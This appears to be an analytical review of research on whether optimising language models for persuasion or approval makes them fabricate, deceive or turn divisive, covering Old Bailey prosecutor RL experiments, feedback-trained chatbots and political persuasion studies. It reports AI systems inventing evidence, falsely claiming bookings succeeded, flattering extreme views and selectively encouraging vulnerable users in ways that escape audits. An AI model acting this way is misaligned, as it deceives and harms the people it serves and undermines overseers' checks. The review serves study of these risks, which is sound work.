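
Wei and colleagues gave their audience the chance to answer back. They drew on records of 1,221 Old Bailey trials between 1674 and 1913, and kept 100 of them for testing. The prosecutor was Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, and the juror, a larger model, replied to each of the three speeches and stated a probability of guilt. The reward for the whole trial was

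r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × r_f

where μ₃ − μ₀ is the change in the juror's probability of guilt over the three speeches, and r_f is a score for laying out the answer correctly. The prompt told the prosecutor to reveal the evidence that would most increase the chance of conviction and to "be honest about what you present".

The stubborn juror initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.1 and has instructions to demand overwhelming, corroborated evidence. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised that probability by an average of 0.49 and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by an average of 0.86, to about 0.96 across the 100 test trials. With an average that high, the juror's verdict can hardly depend on how strong the real evidence was.

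Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by only a little over 25%. Training mainly increased the use of a few strategies: false information, misrepresentation and belief coercion (telling the juror what to believe).

In one trial, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, which a constable had found under a bed. After the first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45, citing the lack of an eyewitness or a confession. The trained prosecutor then said that investigators had found a note in Gutteridge's handwriting: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a public house. Neither the note nor the video was on the evidence list, and video surveillance did not exist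 in the period the records cover.

By objecting, the juror had in effect told the prosecutor what to invent, which helps explain why a stubborn juror made the drift worse. The prosecutor fabricated evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror and in nearly 100% after training against a stubborn one. The list of true evidence was fixed, so once the prosecutor had used the strongest items, inventing more was an easy way to meet a higher standard. Scepticism therefore gives little protection to an audience that can ask for better evidence but cannot check whether it is real.

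The experiment made fabrication unusually effective. The juror's instructions warned that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but added that whatever the prosecutor revealed "is always true". Nothing enforced this, unlike in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. The trial also had no defence lawyer, and the juror never saw the evidence list. Real audiences are less trusting, and a persuader's rivals can warn them, so six fabrications per trial is probably near the upper end of what to expect. These conditions do not undermine the comparison between the two jurors, since both had the same instruction.

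Giving a simulated juror more knowledge might not help much. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered 55.9% of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. After three rounds of misleading arguments, only 27.3% of its answers were still correct, about half the original share.

The drift also appeared in tasks the models weren't trained on. Wei and colleagues tested the prosecutor models in two other roles, as a seller persuading someone to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. Both models made substantially more fabricated claims than before, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. A company that optimises a model for one kind of persuasion therefore can't assume that its behaviour on other tasks will stay the same. The two extra tasks were simple, however. The nutritionist had only five facts to draw on, such as whether herbal tea boosts energy.

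### Which strategies paid, and who did the counting

To find out which strategies were rewarded, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials argued by the two prosecutor models. Some prompts told the prosecutor to use only one named strategy, while others gave no guidance or listed all 42 strategies, of which 31 count as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. The researchers correlated each strategy's use with the juror's final probability of guilt, after removing average differences between cases and between prompts. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations. Logical argument and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point) also had positive correlations.

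These correlations don't show how much a fabrication adds. A prosecutor may fabricate because the juror is resisting, which would make fabrication look less effective than it is. Forceful speeches may also combine several strategies, which would make each look more effective than it is. A cleaner test would compare speeches that are identical except for one false claim.

The juror model also labelled the prosecutors' strategies, so a passage with a strong effect on the model might both raise its belief in guilt and attract a label. Wei and colleagues asked doctoral students to review the labels from 30 trials, and the students agreed with the model 95% of the time. But they were reviewing existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the trials independently. The 30 trials also came only from untrained prosecutors and from prosecutors trained with a penalty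 for misaligned strategies. None came from prosecutors rewarded for belief change alone, so no human has checked the count of more than six fabrications.

The judge was told to count a claim as fabricated only if it added a specific, checkable fact, such as a named person, a document or a date, and to leave out doubtful cases. It seems not to have followed these instructions perfectly. The study presents the claim that no one reported a phantom in Hammersmith as a fabrication, but this is a statement about missing evidence, which the instructions say not to count. It is much harder to dispute that an invented confession or video is a fabrication, and the examples from trained prosecutors are mostly of that kind.

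The list of strategies also has gaps. It classes appeals to fear and guilt, time pressure, and playing on a listener's existing beliefs as acceptable, and it has no category for setting one group against another. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about divisive content, though its evidence of drift toward fabrication is strong.

Both main studies used small models. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-14B but tested nothing larger. They point to a simulated vending business in which Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, used misaligned tactics when negotiating with suppliers. This suggests that capability alone does not prevent the behaviour, but it is not evidence of drift because there is no comparison with the same model before it was optimised. A larger model might find better honest arguments or invent evidence that is harder to detect.

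### Lying or failing to recognise a fabrication

Wei and colleagues tested whether the model was deceiving knowingly or failing to recognise fabrications. They took 100 fabricated claims from each prosecutor at the start, middle and end of training, and asked every version of the model whether each claim was true. In one test, they gave the model only the case and the evidence. In the other, they gave it the trial up to just before the fabrication, when a judge interrupted with a question that it had to answer truthfully.

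Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise as false, which fits the impression that they had become more blatant. But later versions of the model were worse than earlier ones at recognising any given set of fabrications. All versions made more mistakes in the role of prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are knowing deception, while others occur because the model fails to recognise that the claim is unsupported.

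The test outside the courtroom supports this reasonably well. The test in the courtroom is harder to interpret, because a model that has just misled a juror may go on to mislead the judge. When it answers "true", it could be mistaken or still lying. Neither test shows whether the model represented the claim as false while writing it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave their trained models a private space to reason before answering. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often the models justified whatever behaviour the training had rewarded. This suggests that knowing deception and honest error may not be cleanly separate in a trained model, because training can change what the model accepts as true or justified as well as what it writes. A developer who asks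 the trained model to check its own claims would then be relying on an ability that the training has weakened.

### Targeting the users who can be misled

Williams and colleagues studied chatbots trained on user ratings, which companies can collect for free. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings over several rounds. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

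In one scenario, a user asked for help with a booking and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The trained chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another scenario, users asked political questions that revealed their views, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. Agreeing with a user's hostility toward another group is an easy way to win approval, and members of that group do not rate the response.

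The most worrying result came from a scenario resembling therapy, in which users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on it. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. At that rate, an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues also found that scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often changed little after training.

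The researchers wrote the rules for how vulnerable users would respond, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are or how they really behave. It shows that if they exist and the system can identify them, training can teach the system to treat them harmfully with little change in its average behaviour. The same could happen in a campaign that tailors its messages to each recipient, so a low overall rate of deception would not rule out a high rate among the few people on whom it works.

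### Training toward accuracy, and training that changed little

Language models already produce plenty of deceptive content that selection could favour. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in four kinds of conversation, including the house-viewing task that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. When given ordinary goals and no instruction to deceive, the models were deceptive in about 26% of their turns. This is far higher than the 2% of drafts in the earlier calculation, although the definition of deception here is broader.

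Abdulhai and colleagues define deception by its effect on the listener. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the distance between the listener's belief and the truth. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a house has a garage, and the seller's answer raises this to 90%. If there is a garage, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but if there isn't, it rises to 0.9. The measure can also detect a misleading answer that contains no false sentence. It only works where the truth is known, and in the house-viewing task the truth consists of five yes-or-no features.

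A model trained with a reward that penalised deception was 77.6% less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models. Reinforcement learning can therefore also reduce deception if the reward depends on the truth.

Abdulhai and colleagues also report an average deception rate of 43% for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. An average for a group of models doesn't isolate the effect of their training, though this one would fit the idea that training on approval encourages deception. A better comparison would test each model before and after this training, with everything else unchanged.

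Training for persuasion does not always make a model more persuasive, either. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained one Llama model in three stages and tested the resulting texts on 835 people in the United States. The model had refused requests to make a text more persuasive, so the first stage trained it on conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals. The second stage used examples of persuasive arguments. The third used pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained the model to prefer the one that had changed people's ratings more.

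Texts from the second stage changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the first. The third stage was the closest to training on an audience's response, and it added almost nothing (0.03). GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones. The third stage may have added so little because it used a fixed collection of other people's arguments, whereas the models in the main studies learned from reactions to their own drafts. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't measure deception, so their results can't show whether the texts became less truthful from one stage to the next.

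## Does the same trade-off appear with human audiences?

In experiments with people, the methods that made language models more persuasive usually made their factual claims less accurate. But selecting for persuasion had only a small effect on accuracy, and people seem to have found false claims about as convincing as true ones. None of the main experiments measured hostility between groups.

El and Zou's preference test involved only 38 people and product descriptions that were rarely false, so it is weak evidence either way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test, with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the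 statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

A language model with web access then scored the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, though all the messages came from one version of GPT-4o. The design meets the main requirements for evidence of drift, because the researchers ran the same models with and without optimisation and judged accuracy separately from persuasion. *Science* published the study later in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, and its abstract repeats the preprint's main figures and conclusion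 about accuracy.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The part of the *Levers* study most like a campaign's testing loop used best-of-n selection. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. In later conversations, this reward model picked the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn.

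Using a reward model to select among candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, by an average of 2.32 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

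The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues. This raised the persuasive effect by 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Dalmiere and colleagues got a similarly weak result from training a model on a fixed collection of other people's arguments.

The table shows how accuracy changed alongside persuasion, in percentage points.

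| Comparison | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with the reward model, against without | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models fine-tuned on persuasive dialogues, against not | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| The most persuasive combinations of methods, against the average | +6.5 | −13.7 |
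| Llama-3.1-405B told to use fabricated information, against the ordinary information prompt | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The first row is the cleanest evidence of drift with a human audience. The models and instructions were the same, nobody asked for falsehoods, and the only difference was that replies were selected for predicted persuasiveness. Accuracy fell only slightly, with about two more inaccurate claims in every hundred, whereas Wei and colleagues' prosecutor came to make about six times as many fabricated claims. One likely reason the fall was small is that the *Levers* researchers did not retrain the writing model on the selected replies, so the drift could not compound over successive rounds.

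Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues made the Llama models more accurate, so examples of successful persuasion don't necessarily teach a model to mislead. However, many of those dialogues came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have learned to imitate a more accurate model.

The two versions of GPT-4o show the largest fall in accuracy from a single change, but this fall is harder to interpret. The versions are probably the same size and differ in their post-training. Outsiders can't see what that training rewarded, so the fall may have had nothing to do with optimising for approval or persuasion.

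### More claims, and less accurate ones

The models in the *Levers* study also received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or listen carefully before making any argument. The most persuasive was the information prompt, an instruction to provide plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. It outperformed the simplest instruction by 2.29 points, compared with 1.37 points for the next best. The instructions to appeal to moral values and to listen carefully first did worse than the simplest instruction.

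The information prompt also lowered accuracy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt and 78% with the others. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. The prompt was meant to elicit good facts, so the extra falsehoods were a side effect. A person wrote the prompt, but a sender who tested all eight prompts and kept the most persuasive one would have chosen it without knowing that it lowered accuracy.

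Part of the change was in the number of claims. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts. At the accuracy rates above, the information prompt produced roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two, but also about sixteen accurate claims instead of seven or eight.

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the number of claims drives persuasion. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point gain in persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few prompts the uncertainty interval is wide (0.05 to 0.99), so this result would not be convincing on its own. The results with the reward model provide some support. Using it added 1.15 claims per conversation in the Llama models, where it clearly increased persuasion, but only 0.32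 in the commercial models of the third experiment, where the gain in persuasion was smaller.

If making more claims persuades people, selecting for persuasion will push the model to make more of them. The study does not establish why the extra claims are less accurate. The model may plausibly use the facts it knows best before turning to ones it knows less well, much as the Old Bailey prosecutor ran out of real evidence. This would also explain why the most persuasive combinations of methods produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with study-wide averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%.

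Larger models were more accurate when the researchers gave all models the same conversational training, but not reliably so among the commercial models. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the far smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5's rate was about 13 percentage points lower, although it was more than two years older than GPT-4.5. Across all models and conditions, 81% of claims were accurate.

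### Slowing the models down

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the importance of volume more directly. They compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points more.

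The researchers then held the models to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, about 50 words every 92 seconds. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Under these limits, the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI. The limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of claims. But in a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

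Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A very persuasive model therefore need not be less accurate than human persuaders. The researchers instructed the models to persuade with information but did not train them on the participants' responses, so the comparison does not test for drift.

### Whether the false claims persuaded

A fall in accuracy could be a cause of greater persuasion or a by-product of it. To distinguish the two, the *Levers* researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about one point either way, so any gain from the instruction to fabricate was probably less than half a point.

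This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the model hardly changed its behaviour. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 points, which was unlikely to change opinions much. We can infer little from this result about messages that are mostly invented.

A broader analysis avoids this problem by comparing all the conditions in the study. Those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The comparison with expert persuaders gave a similar result, with accurate and inaccurate claims about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%, which would be surprising if people had been discounting the false ones. Participants also had little idea when a persuader was misleading them. The share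 of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These are correlations, but they fit the fabrication experiment, and together they make "by-product" the better description for arguments about policy. In the earlier calculation with twelve email drafts, fabrication spread because fabricated drafts outscored honest ones. The evidence from people suggests that it would spread less directly, because adding a false claim to a draft would raise its score only about as much as adding a true one. Selection would then favour falsehood only where false claims are easier to produce than true ones. On a familiar policy question, a model may have many true claims to use before false ones become easier to produce.

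### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

True claims are scarcer when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a staged moon landing. A model then argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

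The first three of their four experiments used GPT-4o. In two of them, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, it instructed the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The table gives the change in belief on a 0–100 scale and the share of the model's supporting claims that were false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
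|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, free to invent | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model was allowed to make things up, it promoted the theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Instructing it to be accurate made it more than 60% less effective at promoting them but did not significantly change how well it debunked them. The instruction therefore reduced persuasion mainly when the facts were against the side the model was arguing.

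The instruction reduced the model's effect in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so, often because it began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was free to invent. On these figures, weaker arguments and failures to promote the theory each account for roughly half of the overall fall in effect.

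The comparison is weaker because Costello and colleagues recruited participants separately for each experiment instead of randomly assigning them to a model with or without the instruction. They also did not preregister the third experiment. The new prompt both withdrew permission to make things up and demanded accuracy, so we can't tell from the results which mattered more. Even so, chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large fall on one side when the other side barely changed.

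The researchers told the model which conclusion to promote and initially allowed it to lie, so none of this is drift. But the experiments do show what a sender promoting a false conclusion gains from being allowed to make things up. A campaign defending a false claim has a stronger incentive to fabricate than one arguing about the merits of a tax.

The models could also mislead people without making false statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theories, by 10.7 points for the model without safeguards and 11.5 for the standard one. Scoring claims one at a time will miss this kind of deception. The *Levers* study scored claims this way, so its figures may underestimate how much its models misled people.

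The fourth experiment tested four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. When Gemini 3 Pro promoted a theory, 88.6% of its claims were false, and belief rose by 16.1 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, 40.7% of claims were false, yet belief rose by 23.2 points. The models differ in many other ways, but these results do not suggest that more lying means more persuasion. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such requests, although most developers had not.

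People's beliefs also differed from what they were willing to repeat. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the proportion who would publicly post in favour of the theory by 23.9 points, whereas promotion by Claude or Grok 4 raised it by less than 9 points. A sender who optimised for sharing would therefore have gained less from these misleading arguments than one who optimised for belief.

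### Clicks from a real audience

The participants in all of these experiments knew they were taking part in research. In Jiang and colleagues' trial of AdLlama, by contrast, Facebook users were simply looking at advertisements, and the model had been trained on their clicks. The trial covered 640,000 ad variations and is the closest of these studies to ordinary commercial use, but none of its main outcomes measured accuracy or hostility.

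Advertisers using AdLlama created 18.5% more variations than those using the imitation model, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a sign of satisfaction. The advertisers could edit or reject anything the model wrote. Their review could have limited drift, because advertisers know their products and can remove false claims, but it could also have let flattering errors through, because advertisers benefit from them.

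The missing measurement of fabrication would be fairly easy to make. AdLlama rewrites text that the advertiser supplies, so an auditor could check each variation for claims that are not in the original. Comparing AdLlama with the imitation model would then show whether training on clicks increased fabrication.

### Hostility between groups

Messages can become less accurate without becoming more divisive. An invented figure about hospital waiting times may set no group against another, while accurate crime figures selected to make newcomers look dangerous may be very divisive. The *Levers* study covered immigration among other subjects, but its analysis of content mainly measured the number of claims and their accuracy. Its reward model may have given higher scores to hostile replies, to mild ones or to neither.

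None of the eight prompts asked the model to blame a group or stir up anger, so the success of the information prompt does not show that facts persuade better than hostility. A message can also be both informative and hostile, for example when a model fills it with facts about the failings of a minority.

In the other experiments, participants answered questions about the manner of the conversation. Costello and colleagues had them rate the model from adversarial to collaborative, and participants in the first two experiments rated it more collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy theory. The comparison with expert persuaders included ratings of empathy and enjoyment. These questions concern how the model treated the participant, and a model could be warm and attentive to that person while blaming their problems on other people.

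### From a survey to an election

The *Levers* conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have collected their fixed fee after two exchanges. That shows some willingness to discuss politics with a machine, but the participants had signed up for paid research. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many other people would keep up such demanding conversations, which information-heavy persuasion depends on. A campaign that sends short messages to inattentive people would have less room for extra claims, so accuracy might suffer less or in a different way.

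The effects also faded. In the *Levers* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A message sent in the last week of a campaign would avoid most of this decay.

Elections also have opponents, who can attack the messenger as well as the message. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction's effect by 28%. The corrections were accurate, so distrust of AI does not selectively weaken false claims.

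Factual rebuttals may do better. When Costello and colleagues followed the misleading conversations with one that refuted the false claims, belief in the theories fell below its starting point. But every misled participant received that rebuttal immediately, along with a notice that the first model might have used false information, whereas voters usually have to come across corrections by themselves.

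None of these experiments measured votes. The nearest substitute is a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. A model can therefore affect what people do as well as what they say they think, at least when little money is at stake. However, the mechanism behind the loss of accuracy may not apply to donations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at prompting political action, so a campaign that optimises for donations may not face the same pressure to make more claims.

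## Which measures of success reward divisive content?

Optimisation favours divisive content only if such content improves the measure the sender uses. Posts that mention political opponents get more shares, and rude posts get more likes. But attack advertisements win no more votes on average than other advertisements. The evidence on donations is thin and contradictory.

Most of the relevant studies cover the United States, and few measure divisive content directly. Many count negative words, or insults aimed at a single politician, and neither necessarily sets one group against another.

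### Attention

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets from American news organisations and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. In each post, they counted words that referred to the other political side (the out-group), such as politicians' names and labels like "leftist", as well as words about the poster's own side and several kinds of emotional language. They then estimated how the number of shares changed with each extra word of a given kind, controlling for the account's follower count and for links, photos and videos.

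Each additional word about the other side was associated with 67% more shares on average. The figure was 99% for members of Congress and 41% for news organisations. Words about the author's own side made no clear difference, so political content in general doesn't explain the result.

But a mention of opponents need not be hostile. One of the most shared posts from a liberal news organisation simply reported Donald Trump's impeachment. Facebook's reaction buttons better indicate how readers felt. Each out-group word roughly doubled the number of "angry" reactions and had no clear effect on "love" reactions. This suggests that many posts provoked anger, whether or not their authors meant them to. Dramatic events may lead people to mention opponents and to share posts, so the wording probably accounts for only part of the 67%.

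An earlier study by Brady and colleagues (2017) looked at moral-emotional words, which express both a moral judgement and an emotion. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, the study found that each such word in a tweet about a contentious topic raised the tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. Rathje and colleagues also found an increase in their own data, but it averaged only 10%.

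*Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media* (Motte, 2025), a preliminary paper, comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. Motte used 3 million tweets from 2017 to 2022 and compared those that the same member of Congress posted in the same week. An automated system rated how toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful, each tweet was. After Motte accounted for topic, emotional appeals and the strength of any criticism, toxic tweets still received 17% more likes, or about 130 extra on an average tweet.

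Only one of these attention studies, *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023), draws on randomised tests. It analysed 12,448 tests in which Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, showed random groups of visitors different headlines for the same story. Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines, and the most promising ones went into a test. The tests analysed covered 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. The table compares the results with those of Rathje and colleagues and Motte.

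| Feature of the message | Measure of attention | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more out-group word | Shares of political posts | +67% | Different posts |
| One more negative word | Shares of political posts | +14% | Different posts |
| One more moral-emotional word | Shares of political posts | +10% | Different posts |
| One more positive word | Shares of political posts | −5% | Different posts |
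| Toxic wording | Likes on tweets by members of Congress | +17% | Same politician, same week |
| One more negative word | Clicks on Upworthy headlines | +2.3% | Randomised headlines, same story |
| One more positive word | Clicks on Upworthy headlines | −1.0% | Randomised headlines, same story |

Each additional negative word was associated with 14% more shares in the political posts but only 2.3% more clicks in the headline tests. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw an Upworthy headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise this to about 1.42%. The 14% and 2.3% figures are not directly comparable, because sharing a political post is public, unlike clicking on a headline. Still, we would expect a gap like this if bad news attracts attention however it is worded, because the headline tests exclude that effect by comparing different headlines for the same story. They don't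 isolate the effect of individual words, since a headline containing "awful" may also be more vivid in other ways.

The most common negative words in the headlines were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", none of which expresses blame towards a group. The Upworthy tests therefore provide good evidence that optimising for clicks rewards negativity, but little evidence that it rewards hostility between groups.

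Even a small advantage can add up. In the earlier calculation with twelve email drafts, a trait with an advantage of only a tenth of a standard deviation would rise from 2% of drafts to about 9% after ten rounds. This assumes the advantage lasts, and Motte's results suggest it may not. Politicians who were already unusually toxic gained no engagement from further toxic tweets. A politician who optimised for likes might therefore become ruder for a while and then level off.

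Toxic tweets also gained most when they targeted individuals and less when they targeted parties or social groups. The reward for divisive content in the strict sense may therefore be smaller than 17%.

Newer evidence mostly supports the link between hostility and attention. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports the pattern in its title. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) examined posts by partisan accounts around Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, both in July 2024. Hostility toward the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement for both parties. Immediately after the events, solidarity with the poster's own side became much more important, so the same engagement measure can reward different content from one week to the next.

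News coverage is another form of attention. Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026), in *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, used GPT-4o to find personal insults in 2.2 million public statements by members of the 118th Congress (2023–2025). They counted attacks on individuals and on the character of a whole party, such as "Republicans are fascists". The more often members insulted others, the more media coverage they received. According to a release from the Kellogg Institute at the University of Notre Dame, a member who devoted 5% of their communication to personal attacks got about as much cable news coverage as one who devoted 45% to policy debate. The study is descriptive, so it can't rule out that journalists already followed some of these members for other reasons.

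Attention is also a poor guide to what people say they want. Motte cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 70% of Americans said that elected officials should avoid aggressive language.

### Belief change and votes

The results for votes are different. In *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) combined 111 studies that compared negative advertisements or campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones. People remembered the negative ones somewhat better (by about 0.3 standard deviations). Attacks slightly reduced people's liking for the target (by 0.14 standard deviations), but reduced their liking for the attacker more (by 0.21).

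Of 43 findings about votes, only 12 favoured the attacker, and the average effect was close to zero. A campaign would therefore have no general reason to choose attacks if it scored its advertisements by votes, but it would tend to choose them if it scored advertisements by how well people remembered them.

The evidence that attacks damage the attacker more than the target is weaker, because the figures for the two effects come from partly different sets of studies. Only ten studies compared both effects directly, and their results were too mixed to show which was larger. *What the research shows*, a later review by the Polarization Research Lab, concludes more firmly that the attacker loses more. It adds that any gains are usually brief and limited to small groups of voters.

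An average near zero could hide some attacks that work very well. The 2004 advertisements by Swift Boat Veterans for Truth are a famous example of an apparently successful attack. But Lau and colleagues point out that the same consultants made a 2005 advertisement in which the former wife of the Democratic candidate for governor of New Jersey criticised him. It backfired, and he won easily. To find out whether attacks work more often than other approaches, researchers need results from failed advertisements as well as famous ones.

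In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed every relevant experiment that 51 campaigns on the Democratic side ran through Swayable, a testing company, in 2018 and 2020. The 146 experiments covered 617 video advertisements. Participants watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Because the researchers had the full archive, neither the campaigns nor the company could leave out disappointing results.

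The average advertisement raised support by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, and the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 1.4 points. (*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects this standard deviation from the article's 1.5.) In 2020, the average effect was 1.2 points in races below the presidency, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.8 points in the presidential race, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.3. Advertisements were therefore commonly 50% more or less effective than average, and testing could find better ones.

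Research assistants rated the advertisements for traits that academics and campaign staff consider important, including tone, anger, enthusiasm and name-calling. The researchers then ran 39 checks of whether a trait predicted success across different elections. The only consistent result was that "pushier" advertisements made people view the candidate more favourably in both sets of 2020 races, but these advertisements did not consistently affect vote choice. Negative advertisements were not reliably more or less effective than positive ones.

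Hewitt and colleagues note that an earlier series of 59 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) also found at best limited evidence that tone affects the success of presidential advertisements. Swayable similarly reports in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that the best advertisements in its 2025 tests persuaded people whatever issue they covered. The company sells these tests, so it benefits if campaigns believe they can't predict for themselves which advertisements will work best.

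Despite these results, a campaign optimising for votes could still turn to attacks, because testing can pick up a pattern that holds only for that campaign's audience at the time. In the 2020 races below the presidency, the main traits together explained 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to the errata, but in the presidential race they explained essentially none. Testing might push one campaign toward attacks and another away from them, but the evidence gives no reason to expect a consistent drift toward negativity across many campaigns.

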